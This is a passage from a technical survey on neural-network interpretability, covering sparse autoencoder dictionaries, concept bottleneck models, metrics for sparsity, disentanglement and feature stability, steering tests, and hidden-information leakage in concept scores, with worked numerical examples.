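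Lower L0 also generally went with higher dominance in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which defines dominance as an entry's share of the total activation on an input. Across hundreds of SAEs with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 entries, the ten most frequently active entries had a median share of 7.8%, and in some SAEs the share was above 30%. A stricter limit on L0 may therefore partly just remove weak entries and leave the strong ones with a larger share of the activation.

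The dominant entries were also harder to interpret and more often had near-duplicates. Averaging equally over all entries can hide this, because thousands of clean but rarely used entries outweigh a few bad ones. Someone who wants to explain a model's decisions should check the most dominant entries first, since they appear in the most explanations and contribute the most to them.

### Bottlenecks built from a dictionary

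A designer can build a concept bottleneck from concepts an SAE has found instead of asking people or a language model to propose them. Stammer and colleagues' pruned bottlenecks did this for images. The simplest version, DN-CBM from 2024, uses the SAE's activations directly as concept scores. It names each concept after the text whose CLIP vector is closest to the concept's direction, so it works only with CLIP.

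De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, object that the name of an entry is only a guess about what it detects. Their method uses the SAE to propose concepts and then learns those concepts again from labels:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of any image classifier, with at most four times as many entries as neurons, and remove entries that are almost never active.
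2. Show a language model that can read images ten pictures that activate an entry and ten that don't, and ask it for a name.
3. Ask the model whether the named concept is present in up to 1,000 pictures. Half of them activate the entry, and some of the others closely resemble those that do.
4. Train a new concept layer on these answers, followed by a sparse label layer.

The language model can make mistakes in naming and labelling. If it gives the name "striped wing" to an entry that actually responds to dark wings, the labels in step 3 train the new concept layer to detect stripes. The bottleneck then fits the name better but is less faithful to the original network. De Santis and colleagues keep the dictionary small to limit the amount of labelling. At the same sparsity, their bottleneck was more accurate than earlier ones.

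Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, use CLIP's text vectors to avoid having to label pictures. They name the SAE's entries, discard names that are not visual or are irrelevant to the task, and choose a set of concepts whose text vectors together rebuild the image vectors well. They approximate each new image's vector with a sparse weighted sum of these text vectors. They discard whatever the sum doesn't capture, and a linear layer predicts the class from the rest.

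On 11 datasets, this bottleneck classified 86.97% of images correctly on average, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the full CLIP vectors. The scores for each image are sparse, but the weights between concepts and classes can all be non-zero. The scores rely on CLIP's text vector for a concept's name pointing in the same direction as that concept in images. The high accuracy alone doesn't prove that it does.

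### Two ways to choose a cone

Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that bottlenecks and SAEs both learn a set of directions and usually give each one a score of zero or more. All the weighted sums of the directions with such scores as weights form a cone. Bottleneck training uses concept labels to help find the cone, while SAE training looks for one that reconstructs the activations with few nonzero scores.

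In the example with two neurons, the directions for "bed" and "lamp" span a cone, the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. The window direction (0.6, 0.8) lies inside this cone, but (−0.6, 0.8) does not. The cone description fits less well for bottlenecks such as Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint models, where the scores that reach the label layer can be negative.

Rocchi and colleagues use the cones to check SAEs. Small changes in the settings can produce very different dictionaries with almost the same reconstruction error, so the error can't show which dictionary is meaningful. A bottleneck trained on labelled concepts provides a partial reference. If a few SAE entries can rebuild the direction for "wing bar", the SAE has probably found something close to that concept. The reference is only partial because the SAE can contain many concepts for which the bottleneck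 has no labels.

Containment counts as evidence only when a small number of entries is enough to rebuild the concept direction. The three colour arrows from the first example of superposition, 120 degrees apart, form a cone that covers the whole plane, so a dictionary like this can rebuild every possible concept direction, including random ones. Even when a few entries are enough, "window" could be a mixture of "bed" and "lamp", so Rocchi and colleagues also compare whether the entries and the labelled concepts are active on the same images.

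### Splitting channels in the network itself

An SAE only approximates the layer it describes, so replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction can change the network's predictions. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this error by splitting a polysemantic channel into several channels that together give the original value.

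One channel of the image network ResNet-50 responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. Hesse and colleagues found that different channels in the previous layer caused the two responses, and they used this to separate them. They made one copy of the channel without the connections that mattered mainly for cauliflowers, and another without those that mattered mainly for clocks. Both copies still contain the shared connections, so a third channel subtracts these once:

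(clock + shared) + (cauliflower + shared) − shared = clock + cauliflower + shared

Hesse and colleagues applied the method to all the channels in the second-to-last layer that met their definition of polysemantic. On images of its own concept, a new channel averaged 114% or 125% of the original activation, depending on which of the two concepts it represented. On images of the other concept, it averaged −9% or −21%. The method needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time, and they tested it only in that layer.

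*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labels. For the inputs that activate a neuron most, it calculates how much each neuron in the previous layer contributes, then clusters these contributions. Each cluster becomes a new subunit. An incoming weight goes to the subunit for which it clearly matters most, or is split equally among several subunits if it doesn't clearly matter most for any one of them.

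Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and violins and has incoming weights of 2, 3 and 1. The first weight matters for dogs, the second for violins and the third for both. The neuron can be split into a dog subunit with weights (2, 0, 0.5) and a violin subunit with weights (0, 3, 0.5). If the previous layer's activations are (1, 0, 1), the dog subunit has a value of 2.5 and the violin subunit 0.5. Their sum is 3, which is also the original neuron's value before its non-linear function, so the network's output doesn't change.

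In tests on several vision networks, including DINOv2, DUNE's subunits were about as monosemantic as the features from the best other methods, or more so. This makes DUNE attractive when a designer can't accept any change in the predictions. However, the rest of the network still receives only the sum of the subunits, so it can't distinguish a dog from a violin using this neuron alone. DUNE also splits each neuron separately. If the network spreads "dog" over twenty neurons, DUNE may produce twenty dog subunits, whereas a dictionary could in principle represent the concept with one entry.

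## Measuring sparsity and disentanglement

Sparsity is easier to measure than disentanglement because active features can be counted without knowing what they represent. Disentanglement scores require inputs with known concepts, and most test only how well features track those concepts. A feature can score well even if steering it changes several concepts, and it may not reappear in a second training run.

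### Counting active features

The usual starting point is the average L0 over many inputs. On its own it can mislead, since an autoencoder that never activates a feature has an L0 of 0. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) therefore also reports the loss recovered, which compares a language model's prediction error with its own activations, with the autoencoder's reconstructions in their place, and with zeros in their place:

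loss recovered = 1 − (error with reconstructions − original error) / (error with zeros − original error)

Suppose a model's error is 3.0 normally, 3.2 when a layer's output is replaced with its reconstruction, and 11.0 when it is replaced with zeros. The loss recovered is then 1 − 0.2/8 = 97.5%. Replacing a whole layer with zeros does so much damage that mediocre reconstructions also look good. A reconstruction that raised the error to 3.8 would still score 90%.

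L0 counts a tiny activation the same as a large one. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) wanted a measure that stays the same when all activations double and barely changes when the activations shift slightly. One of their solutions is a normalised L1, the sum of the activations divided by the largest one. This measure equals n when n features are equally active and the rest are inactive.

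*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) uses two other measures that ignore scale. Hoyer sparsity for a vector of d activations is

(√d − L1/L2) / (√d − 1),

where L2 is the square root of the sum of squares. The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, sorts the absolute activations from smallest (a₁) to largest (a_d) and computes

Σᵢ (2i − d − 1)aᵢ / (d × Σᵢ aᵢ).

Both measures are 0 when all activations are equal and close to 1 when one feature accounts for nearly all of the total activation. The table shows their values for the four activation vectors from the first section.

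| Activation vector | L0 | Normalised L1 | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.01, 0.6, 0.01, 0.01) | 5 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| (0.3, 0, 0.2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.67 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

All three new measures give the third vector almost the same score as the first, and the fourth exactly the same score. Normalised L1 is the easiest to interpret because its value is roughly a number of features. Hoyer sparsity depends on the total number of features. If only two features are active, and equally so, the score is 0.66 with 5 features in total but 0.99 with 5,000.

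On artificial data with a known number of active features, Deng and colleagues found that normalised L1 was close to the true number up to about 20 and then levelled off, while L0 was too high. For a dictionary with an L0 in the hundreds, normalised L1 will probably be too low, so reporting both measures makes sense.

### Counting the features behind one concept

A code can have few active features per input and still spread each concept over many features. To check how many features a concept is spread over, researchers train a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only k features, and raise k until the accuracy stops improving.

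The result depends partly on how the tester picks the k features. Mueller and colleagues compared two methods. The first trains a classifier on all features with an L1 penalty and keeps the k features with the largest weights. The second keeps the k features whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the concept. The first worked better for small k, and the second generally overtook it somewhere between k = 5 and k = 10.

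The earlier figure of about ten features per concept holds for most of the sparse autoencoders tested, but results for the ReLU ones had still not levelled off at 50 features. Measuring L0, the number of features active on an input, would have revealed this problem early, since about half of the features in the ReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B were active on a typical input, compared with 0.6% for TopK. The greater sparsity of the TopK autoencoders came with worse reconstruction. They explained about 78% of the variance, compared with 99% for the ReLU ones.

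### Finding the best feature for each concept

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well single features track the concepts. It is the highest absolute correlation between each concept and any feature, averaged over all concepts. An MCC of 1 means every concept has a feature that matches it perfectly, apart from scale. For a concept with several values, such as sentiment, Mueller and colleagues treat each value as a separate yes-or-no concept and average the results.

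Some versions require a different feature for each concept, which can change the score a lot. In the earlier example of 100 rooms, beds and lamps have a correlation of 0.6, so a code with a perfect bed feature and no lamp feature scores (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 if the bed feature may count for both. Mueller and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing features on training sentences and measuring correlations on test sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated. On such a test set, the bed feature would score 1 for beds and 0 for lamps, an average of 0.5.

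Among thousands of features, some will also correlate with a concept by chance. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that for m random features and n labelled inputs, the expected MCC is at least of the order of √(2 log m / n). For 16,000 features, this is about 0.14 with 1,000 inputs and 0.44 with 100. In one of the paper's simulations, with half as many features as inputs, pure noise scored 0.83.

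Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable when the number of features exceeds about a tenth of the number of inputs, so a dictionary of 16,000 features would need about 160,000 labelled inputs. Choosing the features on one set of inputs and scoring them on another removes most of the inflation in the score. A random code of the same size is still a useful baseline.

MCC can also be too low. If two features represent an angle by its sine and cosine, neither feature alone matches the angle, although the two together determine it. A good representation of the days of the week as a loop could therefore have a low MCC.

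### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

A low MCC doesn't show what went wrong. *DCI-ES* (2022) extends a 2018 framework by Eastwood and Williams that separates several possible faults. To use the framework, the tester first trains a classifier to predict each concept from all the features, then reads from it a table R, in which Rᵢⱼ is the importance of feature i for predicting concept j.

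Disentanglement (D) measures whether a feature is important for only one concept. Dividing each row of R by its sum gives shares pᵢⱼ that add up to 1 for each feature. With K concepts, the score of feature i is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ.

Suppose there are two concepts, and a feature has importances of 0.9 and 0.1 for them. Its score is 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1 − 0.14 − 0.33 = 0.53. A feature with importances of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

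The logarithm's base is the number of concepts, so the score depends on how many concepts the tester includes. Adding two concepts that neither feature helps to predict raises the scores from 0.53 to 0.77 and from 0 to 0.5, although the features haven't changed. D values are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same list of concepts.

Completeness (C) measures whether a concept depends on only one feature. It uses the columns of R, divided by their sums to give shares qᵢⱼ. With d features,

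Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log_d qᵢⱼ.

In a large dictionary, C can be high even when a concept is split across several features. A concept that depends equally on both features of a two-feature code has a C of 0, but one that depends equally on ten features out of 10,000 has a C of 0.75. The k-sparse probe shows the split more clearly because it counts features directly.

Informativeness (I) is how accurately a classifier can predict the concept from all the features together. Explicitness (E) measures how simple that classifier can be. To compute E, the tester trains classifiers of increasing capacity, plots error against capacity, and subtracts the normalised area under this curve from 1. E is high if the simplest classifier does as well as the most complex one.

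I and E differ for the earlier pair of features in the 100 rooms, where one feature is active when a room has a bed and the other when it has both a bed and a lamp or neither. A flexible classifier can use these features to identify every room with a lamp, so I is perfect for that classifier. No weighted sum of the two features separates all the rooms with lamps from those without, so a linear classifier gets at most 90 rooms right and E is less than perfect.

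If the scores for disentanglement (D), completeness (C), informativeness (I) and explicitness (E) are all 1, each concept has its own feature, though the features may be in a different order from the concepts or have opposite signs. If only I and E are 1, the features may be any invertible linear mixture of the concepts, so steering one feature could change every concept.

D also tends to rise with the size of the code. Joshi and colleagues built codes whose features were all linear mixtures of the factors. D was about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor and about 0.80 with ten, although the features were just as mixed. So when a dictionary has thousands of entries and only a handful of concepts are tested, a high D is weak evidence of disentanglement unless a baseline of similar size has a much lower D.

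### When concepts really do occur together

Some scores penalize any correlation between features. This is misleading when concepts occur together, as in the example of the 100 rooms, because accurate features are then correlated too. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show strong correlations between attributes in the standard bird dataset.

MCC has the opposite problem, because correlated concepts raise the scores of mixed features. Suppose the first feature is 2 × bed + lamp and the second is bed + 2 × lamp. If beds and lamps are independent and equally common, each feature has a correlation of 0.89 with its main concept. This rises to 0.96 when the correlation between beds and lamps is 0.6, and to 0.99 when it is 0.9. Joshi and colleagues found the same effect in larger simulations, where the MCC of mixed features reached 0.97.

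D distinguished mixed from unmixed features better in those simulations, but it fell to nearly 0 for almost any mixture, so slight mixing scored about the same as a useless code. The share of variance that a linear classifier explains (R²) hardly depended on the correlations. However, R² is equally high for mixed and unmixed features, so it measures only whether the features contain the information.

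### Purity compared with the true labels

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared concept whitening and other methods using purity measures that take the true labels as the standard. For example, a bed feature should be exactly as useful for predicting lamps as the true bed labels are.

They train a small network to predict concept j from feature i alone and measure its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random input with the concept above a random input without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for all pairs form a purity matrix, π(features). Repeating the procedure with the true labels in place of the features gives a reference matrix, π(labels). With k concepts, the Oracle Impurity Score is

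OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(features) − π(labels)‖,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. An OIS of 0 means that the features reveal exactly as much as the labels do, and the maximum is 1.

In the 100 rooms, the true bed labels predict lamps with an AUC of 0.8. The table compares three pairs of features.

| First feature | Second feature | Correlation between them | OIS |
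|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Lamp | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bed axis after whitening | Lamp axis after whitening | 0 | 0.28 |
| Bed | Both objects or neither, used as the lamp feature | 0 | 0.58 |

The OIS ranks the correct pair first, while a score that rewards uncorrelated features would rank it last. The whitened axes score badly on the OIS because each one reveals both objects. The last pair scores badly because its second feature, on its own, reveals nothing about lamps.

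The second measure, the Niche Impurity Score (NIS), detects information about a concept that is spread over several features. For each concept, it leaves out the features whose correlation with the concept is above a threshold, predicts the concept from the rest, and averages the AUC over thresholds from 0 to 1. The NIS is high if, for example, features that seem unrelated to beds can together predict beds.

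To test both measures, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues constructed two codes for five correlated concepts. In the pure code, a feature is a random number between 0.95 and 1 if its concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if absent. The impure code uses the same two ranges but divides each into 16 smaller intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts, so any single feature can be used to tell which of the five concepts are present.

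| Measure (%) | Pure code | Impure code |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| D (higher is better) | 99.99 | 99.50 |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.93 | 99.93 |

D barely changes because the classifier for each concept can rely on that concept's own feature. That feature gets all the importance, and D does not measure what else the feature contains. The NIS also needs a reference value, since even good features can score well above 50%, as the pure code does at 66.3%.

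Purity scores can reveal problems that concept accuracy misses. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave most training images a background colour that depended on the class, the concept bottleneck still recognised the concepts accurately but had higher impurity scores. The main drawback of measuring purity is that it requires concept labels. With 112 bird attributes, the purity matrix has 12,544 entries, and a tester needs enough labelled examples of every attribute to estimate them.

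### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller and colleagues' experiment with generated sentences shows how much these scores can miss. They wrote a grammar that gives each sentence a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

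The grammar also allowed control over the correlations between concepts. Including more positive sentences among the science ones could raise the correlation between "positive" and "science" from 0 to 1 in the training data, while the test data stayed balanced.

The study trained four kinds of autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B: ReLU, TopK, SpaDE and the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between pairs of sentences. For comparison, it tested public autoencoders trained on ordinary text, a randomly initialised autoencoder, the models' neurons, and linear classifiers (probes) trained on the concept labels.

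The probes identified the concepts best until the correlation reached about 0.9. Among the autoencoders, the shift and TopK versions were generally best. The public autoencoders did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences, and much better for the past tense. A tester may therefore not need a special training set for the concepts of interest.

D, I and E were high for every kind of autoencoder. C was low because each concept was spread over several features. The model's own neurons didn't score as high. Like the autoencoder features, the neurons far outnumber the concepts, so the size of the code alone probably doesn't explain the autoencoders' high D.

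### Steering one feature at a time

These scores suggest that steering a concept's best feature should change that concept and leave the others alone. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set the feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that only the steering could change the output. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of each concept value changed.

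They computed two scores from these changes:

selectivity = effect of the feature on its own concept / sum of its effects on other concepts

independence = effect of the concept's own feature / sum of the effects of other concepts' features on it

Both use absolute values and can exceed 1. The table gives the average and, in brackets, the highest score. The correlation is between "positive" and "science" in the autoencoder's training data.

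| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
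| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but this total is spread over many concept values. For a domain feature, the other three concepts have seven values in total, so the average side effect would be a little over half the size of the intended one, which is still far from a clean edit. If the feature changed all seven values as much as its own, its selectivity would be 0.14.

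The highest scores show that some concepts can be steered fairly cleanly. Correlation in the training data doesn't explain the side effects, since average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons.

Another possible explanation is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the features that had the largest estimated effect on the output. The intended effects were generally much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

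They also steered two features at once. Suppose that steering the "science" feature raises the log-odds of "positive" by 1, and steering the "positive" feature raises them by 3. If the features don't interact, steering both should raise them by 4. Across both models and all three kinds of autoencoder, such sums predicted the actual changes almost exactly, with an R² of at least 0.98. But features that don't interact can still each affect several concepts. In this example, steering the "science" feature also changes the sentiment.

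MCC, D and C measure how well a person can read concepts from the features, which may be enough for detection, but not what happens when someone changes a feature. Since the effects of steering add up, a user who has measured all these effects could in principle cancel a side effect by also steering a second feature.

The experiment covers two small models and four concepts, each with a few fixed values, and its sentences are much simpler than ordinary text. The shift autoencoders used the last layer while the others used a middle one, so the table is not a fair ranking of designs. The results still show that high correlational scores don't guarantee selective steering, even in a simple setting.

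### Overlap that matters and overlap that doesn't

Testers often check whether dictionary directions overlap, on the assumption that overlapping features interfere with each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, argue that overlap matters only when both features are active. They define the effective interference between features i and j as

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ × πᵢⱼ × Mᵢⱼ,

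where ρᵢⱼ is the cosine between the two directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both features are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their activations on those inputs. Two features with a cosine of 0.5 that are both active on 0.1% of inputs, with an average product of 4, have an interference of 0.002. With a cosine of only 0.1, but joint activity on 20% of inputs and an average product of 1, the interference is 0.02, ten times as much.

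In autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, overlap across the whole dictionary, measured by cosine similarity, grew during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Cosine similarity alone would have suggested that the features were getting worse.

Positive interference terms mean that two features partly add up in the reconstruction, and negative terms mean that they partly cancel. Costa and Tolooshams recommend reporting positive and negative terms separately, because large terms of opposite sign can sum to nearly zero.

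Costa and Tolooshams's results may help explain the side effects of steering. When they let the encoder weights differ from the decoder directions, as most autoencoders do, features that were often active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, while the encoder weights largely didn't reflect this overlap. The activations can then look clean even though steering one feature adds part of another's direction. But the researchers didn't test steering, and this explanation wouldn't easily cover the side effects Mueller and colleagues saw between nearly uncorrelated concepts.

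Effective interference is a diagnostic, not a quality score. It doesn't show whether a feature is interpretable or whether the model uses it, and it changes when a concept is split or absorbed.

### Training the dictionary again

If a feature reflects something in the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same layer should find it too. Researchers compare the two sets of features by the cosines between their directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average cosine between each feature and its closest counterpart, the share of features for which that cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that also pass a stricter test. The stricter test pairs the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7, which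 still allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a feature had a counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either almost all of the other runs or almost none.

The unstable features mattered less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than the stable ones did. Removing them changed both only slightly, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features.

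Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same part of the feature space in each run, so they were not simply noise. Each autoencoder divided that part differently, so for a concept that falls there, interpreting the group is safer than interpreting any single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder.

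Reproducibility also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small numbers of tokens with reference versions trained on 500 million. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Same partner in both pairings (%) | Shared under the strict test (%) |
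|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1 | 41.1 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2 | 16.9 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |

With 5 million tokens, the loss recovered and the accuracy of single-feature probes were already close to the reference. Yet only 2.2% of the BatchTopK features passed the strict test. Good scores for a dictionary as a whole therefore don't show that its individual features are reproducible.

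Being matched in both pairings is also weak evidence that two features represent the same concept. In one such pair with moderate cosine similarities, the automatic description of the first feature mentioned medical topics such as cancer, while the description of the second mentioned mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility whenever someone makes a claim about an individual feature.

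Feature stability also depends on the number of active features. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable across seeds with 64 active features per input, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Raising the L0 to keep concepts from mixing, as the results on low L0 values suggest, may therefore make features less stable. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone, so a tester who can't do more runs can still identify the features most likely to be unstable.

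A feature that reappears in every run can still be wrong. In the earlier example of a dictionary limited to one entry per room, the mixed entries had a lower error than the correct ones, so every successful run would learn the mixed entries. Reappearing across runs shows that a feature isn't an accident of the random seed, but testing whether it matches the concept requires labels or steering.

### A short test protocol

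1. Divide the labelled inputs into one set for choosing features and another for scoring them. If possible, balance the second set so that the concepts are uncorrelated.
2. Run every test on the layer's own neurons and on a random dictionary of the same size as well.
3. Measure L0, normalised L1 and loss recovered.
4. Train k-sparse probes with k = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50, and note where accuracy levels off.
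5. Compute MCC, then D, C, I and E.
6. If the concepts are correlated in the data, compute the OIS and NIS, and compare them with the values for the true labels.
7. Steer the best feature for each concept and record the change in every concept.
8. Train the dictionary again with several seeds, and mark the features that reappear.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low I | The features don't contain the concept | Try another layer, a larger dictionary or a labelled probe |
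| High I, low E | The information is there, but only a complex classifier can extract it | Don't interpret single features |
| High I and E, low D | Features mix several concepts | Change the dictionary's design or L0 |
| High D, low C | One concept is split over several features | Read and steer the features as a group |
| High D, high OIS | Features track their concepts but reveal too much or too little about others | Look for hidden information before letting people correct the scores |
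| High MCC, but also for the random dictionary | There are too few labelled inputs | Label more inputs |
| High D, low selectivity | The features are good detectors but have side effects | Use them for detection, or measure and correct the side effects |
| Good scores, few features reappear | The dictionary is one of several possible descriptions | Rely on the stable features, or on groups |

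## Checking whether concept scores carry hidden information

A concept score can predict its concept accurately and still contain other information that helps predict the label. Researchers call this leakage and have found it in many kinds of concept bottleneck models, including ones whose concept predictions are almost always correct. Several remedies reduce leakage, but they often lower accuracy, and none can add a concept missing from the model's concept list.

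### Two birds with the same concept

Suppose two species both have wing bars, and a bottleneck gives "has wing bars" a score of 0.51 for species A and 0.59 for species B. Any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the label layer can still separate the two species perfectly by computing 100 × score − 55, which gives −4 for species A and +4 for species B.

The explanation for the second bird would be "species B, because it has wing bars", although species A has them too. Correcting the score by hand can also make a right answer wrong. If a person sees the wing bars on a bird of species A and sets the score to 1, the label layer computes 45 and switches its answer from species A to species B.

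Higher scores don't solve the problem. Scores of 0.93 and 0.99 would separate the species just as well with slightly larger weights. The usual training loss for a concept that is present, −log(score), is only 0.07 and 0.01 at these scores, so training does little to remove the difference.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the exact scores ĉ give about the label y beyond the yes-or-no concepts c:

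I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty. If the two species are equally common, knowing that a bird has wing bars leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its species. Knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the hidden information to the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A score could even encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective.

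### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottlenecks to grade knee x-rays using only one of the ten concepts at a time. They also predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. Depending on the concept, the typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 with the true value, but only 0.44 to 0.50 with a jointly trained bottleneck. The single score must therefore have contained information beyond the concept's value. Adding the other nine concepts lowered the joint model's error only to 0.42.

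Models that learned their concept scores without using the grades came much closer to the true concepts, with errors of 0.56 to 0.79. This suggested that separate training might prevent leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that it doesn't always. They used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to predict whether handwritten digits were odd or even. The data contained no fours or fives, so the true concepts were useless and accuracy should have been 50%. But a label layer trained on the finished concept scores reached 69%.

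The "4" score carries information about other digits because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and this distance differs between a 7 and a 0. The score largely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Concept scores can carry hidden information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues divided the images at random and treated each division as a concept. With one such concept, accuracy was 55.8% using rounded yes-or-no values and 59.2% using exact scores. With 100, it was 78.3% using rounded values and 92.4% using exact scores. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports the opposite, that rounded concepts leak more than exact scores.

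In another test, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed the basic effect on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the label. Accuracy was high with exact scores but dropped to about 50% when they were rounded.

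Sinha and Zhang's survey also collects later evidence that scores don't depend only on their concepts. In one study, bottlenecks still gave values for concepts after researchers had covered the relevant part of the picture. In another, correcting some groups of concepts easily repaired a wrong prediction, while correcting others did not. The survey compares ten designs on six weaknesses and credits four designs with addressing leakage, but none with addressing all six weaknesses.

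### Tests that expose leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) show in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether concept scores carry hidden information. They compared pairs of models with nearly the same concept and label accuracy, then replaced every concept score with its true value. The last column gives the resulting accuracy loss, relative to a label layer trained on the true concepts. λ is the weight of the concept error in joint training.

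| Data | Scores | λ | Concept accuracy (%) | Label accuracy (%) | Loss after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table | Probabilities | 5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 0 |
| Artificial table | Logits | 5 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 30 |
| 2D shapes | Logits | 5 | 99.3 | 96.5 | 0 |
| 2D shapes | Logits | 0.5 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 14 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

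In the last row, a model's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33% when it was given the correct concepts. A drop like this is a sure sign of leakage in a bottleneck, but the absence of a drop doesn't prove that there is no leakage.

Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure leakage directly. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

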